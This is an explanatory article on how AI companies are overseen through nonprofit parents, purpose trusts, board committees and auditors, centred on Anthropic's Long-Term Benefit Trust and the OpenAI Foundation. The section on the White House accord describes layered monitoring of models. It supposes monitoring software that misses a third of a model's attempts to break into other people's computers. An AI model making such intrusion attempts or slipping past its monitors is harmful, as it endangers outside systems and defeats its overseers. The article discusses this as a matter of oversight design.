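# Outside oversight of AI companies through nonprofit parents, purpose trusts and the boards they control

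## Companies, boards and trusts: the parts of an oversight structure

In most companies, investors choose the people in charge. A few companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have given part of that role to an overseeing body. This is a trust, nonprofit board, committee or panel that checks the company's decisions on behalf of other people as well as its investors. The two main examples are the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the company that makes ChatGPT. Both work largely through the company's board of directors, so either is hard to judge without knowing what a board does and who ordinarily controls it.

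### Shareholders, directors and officers

A corporation is an organisation with its own legal identity. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court, and it continues to exist when the people who own or run it leave. Investors give it money in return for shares (lawyers in Delaware say "stock" and "stockholders"), and a share normally carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote.

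Shareholders own the corporation, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages it or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and a majority of shareholders can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* notes, but the board generally makes business decisions. The board acts by majority vote. It selects the officers, most importantly the chief executive, and they hire everyone else and make the daily decisions.

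Suppose an AI company has finished training a model and its own testers are uneasy about it. The officers decide whether to release it. The board can overrule them, or replace the chief executive if she won't listen. The shareholders have no vote on the release, but if they dislike the outcome they can elect different directors or sell their shares. Whoever elects the directors therefore has real influence over the release, but it is indirect and often comes after the fact. Like the shareholders, Anthropic's trust can elect directors but can't decide on the release itself.

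In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs these relations even though both companies have their offices in San Francisco. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes Delaware as a leading jurisdiction of incorporation.

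The charter (formally, the certificate of incorporation) is the public founding document that fixes a corporation's purpose, its kinds of shares, called classes, and the votes that go with each. Founders have a lot of freedom in drafting the charter. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, it can give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. It can also give one director more votes than another and transfer some of the board's powers to somebody else.

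Anthropic has used this freedom heavily. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that a company makes with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes five classes:

- Class A, for public investors, carries one vote per share.
- Class N, mostly for business partners, has the same claim on profits and almost no vote.
- Class E, for employees other than the co-founders, votes on a few limited matters and has no claim on profits.
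- Class F is a single share that the seven co-founders vote through a company called the Founder LLC. It has no claim on profits and 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- Class T, which the LTBT holds, has no claim on profits either, and elects a majority of the directors.

Buyers in the November 2026 offering paid $83 per Class A share, or $81.3 billion in total, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The charter almost completely separates control from investment, which usually go together in a company, so these buyers cannot outvote the holder of either special share.

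Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who holds power for another's benefit. Its two main parts are loyalty, which means putting the corporation and its stockholders ahead of oneself, and care, which means finding out what one needs to know before deciding. In a conventional company, directors may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also serves the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026).

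In practice this duty leaves directors a lot of discretion. Courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, and a board that delays a risky model can usually argue that a disaster would have cost the shareholders more. The duty constrains directors when the financial cost is plain and immediate. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Gadinis argues that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have had to sell, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

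### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and trusts

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors must spend whatever it earns on its purpose. It may own a business, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as charitable.

A charity has no owners, so nobody has an investor's motive to sue when its directors stray from its purpose. Instead, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. This role gave two of them a say in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Delaware's because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and California's because it operates there. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the talks with the two offices lasted nearly a year. The OpenAI Foundation counts the commitments that came out of those reviews as part of its governance structure.

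Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and the public benefit its charter names is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term. OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation controls, is also a PBC.

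In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery clarified how much the PBC form changes directors' duties when it decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. According to Cooley, MPower Financing, a PBC that finances the education of international students, was running out of cash and took a rescue loan from two lenders who already held about a quarter of its common stock. The terms allowed the lenders to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and to end up with about 85% of the company. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. In a conventional company, those directors would have faced the *Revlon* test, which requires a board selling control to follow a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. The judge held that this test cannot govern the directors of a PBC, who have to consider more than price, and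 dismissed the case.

A PBC's directors can turn down money for the sake of the mission, but it may be hard for anyone to make them do so. Under the same statute, they owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit, and they are deemed to have met their duty to stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board that released the worrying model after a careful discussion would probably be about as safe from a lawsuit as a board that held it back.

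In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms require. Trustees are fiduciaries too. The property can be almost anything, including a single share in a company. Trustees normally hold it for named people, called beneficiaries, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries.

### Why an AI company would want an overseeing body

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it began its argument with directors' incentives. Shareholders elect directors and can remove them, and only shareholders can sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. Each of these mechanisms pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interests, even if the law permits them to consider other interests.

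This may be tolerable for an ordinary business, because its customers, workers and suppliers deal with it directly and can bargain for terms that reflect how the deal affects them. The general public has no such chance to bargain. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone outside the bargain an externality, with factory pollution as the usual example. Anthropic claims that the larger a company's externalities, the worse the default arrangement serves outsiders. It expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as enormous benefits. It adds that the laws and norms that restrain other hazardous industries have not caught up with AI. PBC status gives directors latitude to weigh all this but doesn't make them accountable to anyone new, so Anthropic set out to add someone to whom they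 would be accountable.

Anthropic says public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict from day to day, because safety research on the most capable models takes money. It did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary strategy, so the case for the trust rests on rare decisions with extreme stakes.

If Anthropic held back a major model for a few months, it would still have to pay for its computing. The Tech Portal reports that the company had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Some of the financial pressure also comes from inside the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that employees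 hold an estimated $232 billion between them. Keeping Wall Street at a distance therefore addresses only part of the worry about shareholders' money, which is presumably why the LTBT's designers wanted trustees with no financial stake.

An overseeing body is meant to give somebody other than a company's own leaders the power to hold the company to its promises. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. He may well mean it, but the people who make such a promise can withdraw it, and their successors never made it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 public offering, but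 the words had no legal force.

I find no gap in the logic that would sink this argument, though it is worth noticing who makes it.

The fullest statements of this argument come from Anthropic and from the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is also an argument about incentives, with no evidence that directors chosen by outsiders make better decisions when a lot of money is at stake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in a La Nación story that the real test comes if public benefit becomes costly. She also raised the difficulty that an overseeing body restrains only one company and cannot by itself stop competitors, including the makers of open Chinese models, from carrying on.

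### Advising, vetoing and appointing

"Oversight" can mean quite different powers, and the difference matters a great deal. If an overseeing body agrees with the uneasy testers described earlier, for example, what it can do about their concerns depends on which powers it has.

If the body can only advise, the company's officers can release a model immediately even if it tells them to wait. Advice carries some weight when the advisers know the subject well and when ignoring them would embarrass the company. A right to be notified is weaker still. The LTBT's 2023 terms required the company to tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, which gave them time to object but no power to stop those actions.

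A body with a veto can block the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a campaign group's assessment of OpenAI's restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has this power, and decisions on safety and security need its approval. The power is strong but narrow. A veto alone doesn't let a body make the company spend more on security or begin a line of research, and the body can use it only if it hears about a decision before the company carries it out.

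Appointing means choosing the people who decide. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the LTBT can elect and remove certain directors, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who wanted to delay the release would have to persuade those directors or replace them with people who would vote for a delay. They could not give the directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders and have to use their own judgment. Persuading or replacing directors takes time, perhaps too much for a release planned for next week. Over several years, though, the power to appoint gives trustees influence over everything the board decides, including budgets, strategy and the choice of chief executive, and directors know the trustees can remove them.

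### Who elects whom at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hold the single Class T share and use it to elect four of the seven directors. The co-founders effectively control the other three seats through their Class F share.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security practices across both organisations.

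| | Ordinary company | Nonprofit-controlled company (OpenAI) | Trust-controlled company (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the overseeing body's members? | There is no such body | Usually the nonprofit's sitting directors | The sitting trustees; the company chose the first ones |
| Who elects the company's directors? | Shareholders | The nonprofit elects all of them | The trust elects four of seven; shareholders with general votes elect three |
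| Who can remove those directors? | Shareholders | The nonprofit, though not exclusively | The trust for its own directors; other shareholders for the rest |
| Who chooses the chief executive? | The board | The board | The board |

The table simplifies both arrangements. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the directors who appoint that board have largely appointed themselves.

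At Anthropic, it is unclear whether the trust can choose a majority of the board on its own. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright, but that a seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The article predicts that the founders will control that committee. It is a secondhand account and gets the founders' voting share slightly wrong (51% instead of 50.1%), so it deserves some caution. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* separately reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. If the account of the seventh seat is right, the trustees need the committee's consent to fill the seat that would give them a majority.

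## Choosing the form of the overseeing body

The LTBT and the OpenAI Foundation are unusual because they work by electing directors. Most of the bodies that technology companies have set up to check their own conduct can only advise, or can decide only one narrow kind of question, and some didn't last. Companies call many of these bodies independent, so the name of a new council or committee is little guide to its strength. Better guides are which document creates it, who can abolish it, and what happens if the company ignores it.

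### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, break the design of an ethics board into five choices. They define an ethics board as any group whose job is to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and they focus mainly on whether it can reduce large-scale harm from accidents and misuse.

- Its responsibilities could include advising the board of directors, overseeing model releases and research publications, helping to assess the risks of particular systems, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethics principles, and hearing from whistleblowers.
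- Its legal structure can be internal, with employees as members, or external, with a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company.
- Its membership depends on who appoints the first members and their successors, how members leave, how many there are, what they know, and how much time and pay they get.
- Its decision rules fix the majority and the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote), who can call a meeting, and whether decisions bind the company.
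- Its resources are money, information and access to outside experts.

Routine rules about voting, meetings and funding matter a lot. If the required majority is too high, the body can't adopt any decision, and a company that wants to release a model can do so by default. If only the company can call a special meeting, the body can't respond to an emergency. A company that pays the body directly can use the next payment as leverage, which is why Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding.

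What the body can compel the company to do depends most on its legal structure. Employees on an internal committee know whom to ask and hear things informally, but senior management or the board can disband the committee at any time, and members who object to a profitable plan risk their careers. An external body can bind the company through a contract, and its members risk less by objecting. But it takes longer to learn what is going on inside the company, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a commitment because it would limit them.

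The three researchers regard an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company. That seems right for the bodies they studied, none of which could choose directors. Near the end of the paper, they suggest a possible extension in which a company lets its ethics board appoint one or more directors. Anthropic announced the LTBT, which has a similar power, in the same year.

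### Advisory panels at Google and Axon

An advisory panel is the easiest form to create. The company announces it, appoints some members and agrees to listen to them.

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two appointments were controversial, and Google employees petitioned to have those members removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council. According to Schuett and colleagues, Google closed the council one week after announcing it.

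The council's failure shows how easily a company can dissolve such a panel, since Google had chosen the members and needed nobody's consent to dismiss them all. It doesn't show whether outside advice works, because the council had hardly any time to advise on anything. Schuett and colleagues also blame the initial appointments, and suggest that a company should often leave these to a formation committee with enough time and expertise.

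Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, provides a fairer test of advisory bodies because its board was a serious effort by the standards of such bodies. The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board operated for three years. It had eleven members and met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and an outside group, the Policing Project, supplied staff, did research and drafted reports. The board published two annual reports.

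In June 2022, without first consulting the panel, Axon announced plans to develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned publicly, which effectively ended the panel. Later that year Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

Axon announced this plan before asking for the panel's advice, so it never had to reject any. A panel that can only advise depends on the company to bring it questions, and a company has most reason to withhold the embarrassing ones. A right to hear about certain decisions in advance would have helped here, even without a veto.

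Resignation was the strongest response open to the members. It can hurt a company's reputation, but members can only do it once. Those who leave no longer learn what the company is planning, and the company picks their replacements and can give them a narrower job, as Axon did. Schuett and colleagues list a few other informal ways to put pressure on a company: the panel can publish its decisions, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. The threat from employees is probably the most serious at an AI company that competes for a small number of researchers, but a panel can't count on it because the employees decide whether to make it.

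### Committees inside the company

Some companies staff their oversight bodies with their own employees. Microsoft's AETHER committee, which has about twenty members, advises the company's leadership on AI. At DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, an Institutional Review Committee oversees the human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues credit this committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. So a committee with no legal power can still influence an important release when management is willing to listen.

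DeepMind's leaders had wanted something much stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure of a kind nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind was a subsidiary by then, so Google controlled the votes needed for any change of structure and had no obvious reason to give them up. Founders who want independent control are far better placed to get it before they sell the company.

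A committee of the board of directors is stronger than a committee of employees, because its members belong to the body that can dismiss the chief executive. The board normally creates it by resolution, as Nvidia's board did in November 2026 when it established a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* reports that three of the ten directors sit on the committee and that it will meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management. The company's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, which will retain its own outside experts.

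The direct reporting lines and the separate experts are worth copying, since they give the directors information that the chief executive hasn't filtered. But a board that creates a committee by resolution can usually dissolve it or change its members the same way. If officers ignore the committee, its members can take the matter to the full board, where they may be in a minority. A company can make a committee harder to remove by writing it into the charter, and can also give it powers of its own, such as the power of OpenAI's SSC to halt a release.

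Whether a board committee counts as outside oversight depends on who elects the directors. If ordinary shareholders do, the committee ultimately answers to the people whose financial interests it may have to override.

### What the White House accord asks for

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, on 29 September 2026. It includes both a board committee and an external auditor among its four layers of control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from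 those responsible for the other three layers.

According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee is "to oversee and receive reports" and to make sure that the company fixes any problems. An auditor or "evaluator" is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

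Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

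It takes a body with authority over the company to make it act on what an auditor finds. Suppose an auditor discovers that the software meant to catch a model breaking into other people's computers misses a third of the attempts. The auditor can report this, refuse to give the company a clean result, or resign, but it can't delay the next release or dismiss the officer responsible. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem, so the finding's effect depends on how far those directors are willing to act on it.

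An overseeing body needs an auditor because it otherwise has to rely largely on what management tells it. The auditor in turn needs someone independent to receive its report, or it ends up reporting to the people whose work it has criticised. The overseeing body should also have a say in choosing the auditor, because a company that can replace its auditor freely can look for a more agreeable one.

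Legislation can make outside oversight a legal requirement. Under the accord alone, a company that dropped its auditor next year would break its promise but not the law. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois now requires safety audits, that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with provisions on corporate governance and third-party evaluation.

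### The expert panel between OpenAI and Microsoft

Two companies can also create an overseeing body by contract and make payments depend on its findings. OpenAI and Microsoft did this in October 2025 to settle who decides when OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a question their partnership had left open for years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

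Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this limit to the start of the partnership in 2019. He also cites reporting by The Information that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Fortune (2025) reported that, until the new agreement, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so it made sense for them to want a third party to decide.

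Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI.

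This panel had much more formal power than Axon's, because if either company had ignored a finding, the other could have sued for breach of contract, with a great deal of money at stake. But the panel would have decided only the factual question of whether AGI had arrived, with no say in whether OpenAI should release the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for disclosing no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of members.

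The bigger weakness was that OpenAI and Microsoft could change the contract whenever they both agreed to. In February 2026 they said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and are subject to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

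Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and notes that The Verge thought so too. Both inferred this, since OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel when it announced the amendment. The panel may still have something to decide if the provision on research methods survives. But the two companies removed most of its purpose in six months, because a finding of AGI would no longer end the revenue share, and the exclusivity it would have ended is already gone.

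The two companies may have had good business reasons for the change. The panel existed to protect each company from the other, and they had less need for it once they had agreed on fixed dates. Anyone else who had hoped for a credible public verdict on AGI had no right to object. A contract can protect the public only if somebody who represents the public has to consent to changes. This is one attraction of involving a state attorney general, as OpenAI's restructuring agreements do.

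### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further than either Google or Axon by paying for a separate institution, the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board's decisions are binding, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were.

The Oversight Board's structure has two legal parts, a purpose trust and a limited liability company. Meta puts money into the trust and appoints the trustees. The trust funds the company, and the trustees manage it and formally appoint the board's members. The members contract with the company, which supplies their services to Facebook and Instagram. They aren't Meta employees, and Meta doesn't pay them directly.

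Meta funds the Oversight Board's trust several years in advance, so it can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off the money. The budget was about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues described it, and the board's 22 members reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, and they decide by a majority of those present. A committee of members proposes new ones, although Meta and the public can also suggest candidates. These arrangements protect the board far better than an announcement protected Google's council, but Meta could still let the board run out of money by declining to fund the trust again.

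The binding power covers only decisions about content, such as whether a post stays up, and gives the members no control over which AI models Meta trains or releases. Meta is also bound only by contract. Schuett and colleagues stress that an ethics board of this kind can't physically make a company comply, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability under the contract.

That second limit could be serious for an AI company. A court usually measures damages by what the claimant has lost, and an overseeing body loses no money when a company releases a dangerous model against the body's wishes. The contract could fix a penalty in advance, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but the penalty would have to be enormous to deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. They also mention a clause that would let the company's board of directors override an ethics board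 decision if the directors matched the majority by which the ethics board had made it. Companies might find such a clause easier to accept, but the ethics board's decisions would no longer be truly binding.

Meta's example shows that a large company will sometimes bind itself to an outside body. Meta may have agreed because each decision was small. Reinstating a post costs it very little, while holding back a new model for three months could cost an AI company billions. A company's acceptance of rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a ruling that delayed a model.

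The name of a legal form can be misleading. Meta and Anthropic both use purpose trusts, but Meta's holds money and spends it on a review service, while Anthropic's holds a share that lets it elect directors.

### Nonprofit parents and special shares

An overseeing body that can elect directors doesn't need to sue a company that ignores it, because it can replace those directors. A nonprofit parent gets this power from its voting rights in the operating company, and its own charter sets the purpose it must use them for. The nonprofit's directors could vote to sell the business or loosen their control, but state attorneys general supervise charitable assets and can object. With a purpose trust, a trust agreement creates the overseeing body, and the company's charter creates the special share that the body holds. A weakness in either document can undo the arrangement. For example, if ordinary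 shareholders can amend the charter, they can cancel the trust's share however well the trust agreement is drafted.

Both forms leave open who should sit on the overseeing body. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) propose involving the public directly. Their paper is mainly about whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. They doubt that this is safe, and look for other ways to spread control over AI more widely. One suggestion is that a perpetual purpose trust hold a "golden share", a nominal share that can outvote all the others. The committee governing the trust would be either a representative sample of the public, drawn by lot, or a group that stakeholders elect.

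The golden share would be stronger than Anthropic's Class T share, which elects only certain directors. The golden share's holder could elect the entire board and block most charter amendments. Unless the charter said otherwise, though, the committee would still have to act through directors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

Drawing the committee by lot has a clear advantage over the usual methods. Neither the company nor sitting members would choose new members, so nobody would owe them a seat. But randomly chosen citizens would lack expertise. They would need a lot of briefing to judge a dispute about a model's dangers, and much of the relevant information would come from the company. Somebody would also have to decide which public to sample, since Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies with users and potential victims all over the world.

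Seger and colleagues suggest two variations on an oversight board that could ease these problems. Officials such as state governors could nominate candidates, and a randomly drawn group could choose the members from that list. Or two or three members could commit to vote as a public poll or a citizens' assembly directs. The second idea would be hard to reconcile with the duty of a Delaware company's directors to use their own judgment, but the terms of a trust might allow it for a committee that governs the trust.

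The proposal takes up only a few sentences of a long paper and leaves most practical questions unanswered. Meta has run public deliberations on difficult policy questions in many countries, which is some evidence that the selection itself is feasible. However, Meta asked participants only for their opinions and did not transfer any shares.

### Matching the form to the task

A designer can combine several of these forms. A trust can elect directors, the directors can set up a safety committee, and the committee can hire an auditor. The weaker forms work better when combined with stronger ones, because an auditor or adviser whom the company ignores can turn to someone who can replace the people in charge.

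| Form | What creates it | Who can abolish it | What happens if the company ignores it | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory panel | An announcement and appointments by the company | The company, at any time | Members can object in public or resign | The company wants outside knowledge and nobody needs to rely on the panel for protection |
| Committee of the board of directors | A board resolution, or the charter | The board, unless the charter requires the committee | The committee can take the matter to the full board | The directors are already independent and one subject needs closer attention |
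| Panel created by contract between companies | The contract | The companies, if they agree | The other company can sue | Two companies need a referee on a well-defined question |
| Separately funded trust and company | A trust agreement and a contract for services | Whoever the trust's terms allow; the funder can also stop renewing the money | The company is liable under the contract | The body will make many narrow decisions that the company is willing to treat as binding |
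| Nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's charter and its voting rights in the operating company | The nonprofit's directors, subject to state attorneys general | The nonprofit can replace the directors | A nonprofit already owns the business and can keep control as investors come in |
| Trust holding a special share | A trust agreement and the company's charter | Whoever can amend those documents | The trustees can replace the directors they elect | The founders want outside investment and still have the votes to write the charter |

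## Setting up a trust that has a purpose and no beneficiaries

A company can create a special share in its charter, but somebody has to hold it. At Anthropic, the holder is a trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries. For most of the past two centuries, courts would have refused to recognise such a trust. Delaware has allowed them since 2006, and its statute leaves most of the important choices to the trust agreement.

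### Why trusts normally need beneficiaries

A trustee legally owns the trust property. If the property includes shares, she votes them, and outsiders deal with her as the owner. But she can't treat the property as her own, because the beneficiaries can take her to court. If she holds an inheritance for two children and spends it on herself or neglects it, either child can ask a judge to make her repay the loss or to replace her.

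A trust to promote honest journalism has nobody in the children's position, so if the trustee did nothing for ten years, no particular person would have lost anything. In 1804, an English court held in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* that such a trust fails. A woman had left property for the bishop to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that somebody must be able to ask a court to enforce a trust. He also found the words too vague for a court to tell a proper use of the money from an improper one. The property went to her relatives. American courts largely adopted the rule.

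Charitable trusts are the main exception. The law accepts them without named beneficiaries because the attorney general can sue the trustees. Their purposes must be of a recognised kind, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, health or religion. Courts also tolerated a few small private trusts for looking after graves and pets.

The LTBT would have had trouble qualifying as a charity. Its trustees must see that Anthropic balances its mission with its stockholders' financial interests, and a charity can't exist partly to protect private investors' returns. This is probably why the founders chose a non-charitable trust, though neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a reason in 2023. Because the trust isn't charitable, no attorney general routinely oversees its trustees the way two of them oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

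A legislature can answer Grant's objection about enforcement by letting the trust's creator appoint someone who can sue to enforce the trust. Vagueness is harder to fix by statute, and it remains a problem for Anthropic's trust.

### Delaware's statute

Delaware's modern purpose trust grew out of its law on cemeteries. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 312*, which became law in June 2006, widened a subchapter of the state code titled "Cemeteries". It confirmed that people could set up trusts to maintain burial plots and monuments, and allowed trusts for the care of specific animals. It also added a sentence that validated a trust for any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment", even a non-charitable one.

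That general rule now has its own section, § 3556 of title 12. Legislators rewrote most of it with the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which took effect on 21 August 2025. The new version applies to trusts "whenever created", so it covers the LTBT. Its main rules are:

- A trust for a declared purpose is valid even if it has no identifiable beneficiary, and people who receive money from it don't become beneficiaries just for that reason.
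- Anyone whom the trust agreement appoints for the purpose can enforce the trust. If there is no such person, or the last one is unable or unwilling to serve, the Delaware Court of Chancery can appoint somebody. The statute calls this person an enforcer.
- A person with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the agreement says otherwise.
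- The agreement can give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to enforce the trust.
- An enforcer is a fiduciary, again unless the agreement says otherwise.
- Trustees may apply the trust's property only to its intended use.

The older version, in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), already allowed the agreement or the court to appoint someone to enforce the trust. According to the bill's synopsis on Plural Policy, the legislature rewrote it to keep up with modern purpose trust statutes elsewhere. The right to exclude other enforcers is probably the most important addition for a trust like Anthropic's, since it lets the drafters decide who can go to court to enforce it.

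Delaware lets a purpose trust that holds shares last forever. Section 3556 sets no time limit, and title 25 of the state's code exempts personal property held in trust, including shares, from the old rules against tying property up for too long. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, limits many non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years, which could be far too short for a trust meant to oversee the development of advanced AI. The Court of Chancery can modify or end a Delaware purpose trust in some circumstances, though the Delaware Code (2023) lets the trust agreement override that power.

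### Stating the purpose and transferring the share

The trust agreement usually begins by identifying the trust and its property. The agreement behind Meta's Oversight Board, which the Oversight Board (2025) has published, starts with the trust's name, the transfer of property to it, its status as a Delaware non-charitable trust, and a clause making it irrevocable. The creator of an irrevocable trust can't simply cancel it and take the property back.

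According to Morley and colleagues, the LTBT is a common-law trust under Delaware law, created in the traditional way when trustees took property on agreed terms. Delaware also offers a "statutory trust", which is formed by filing a certificate with the state and is a legal entity, like a company. A common-law trust needs no filing and isn't normally a legal entity, so technically the trustees, rather than the trust, hold the Class T share.

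The LTBT has the same purpose as Anthropic, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees don't develop AI themselves, and in 2023 Anthropic described their job as using the trust's powers to ensure that the company responsibly strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic used slightly softer wording, saying that it created the trust "to help ensure" that kind of management. A prospectus summary doesn't change a trust's terms, but the difference shows why their exact wording matters.

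A director whom the trustees elect owes duties to the company. If the trust and the company have the same purpose, she doesn't have to choose between the company's stated mission and a different one that the trustees prefer.

It also creates a drafting problem, because companies change their charters. In 2021 Anthropic's charter committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found, and later versions changed this to the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust agreement that copies the charter's words keeps the old purpose when the charter changes. If the agreement instead refers to whatever the charter says, anyone who can amend the charter can also rewrite the trust's purpose, so copying the words is safer for a trust meant to restrain the company.

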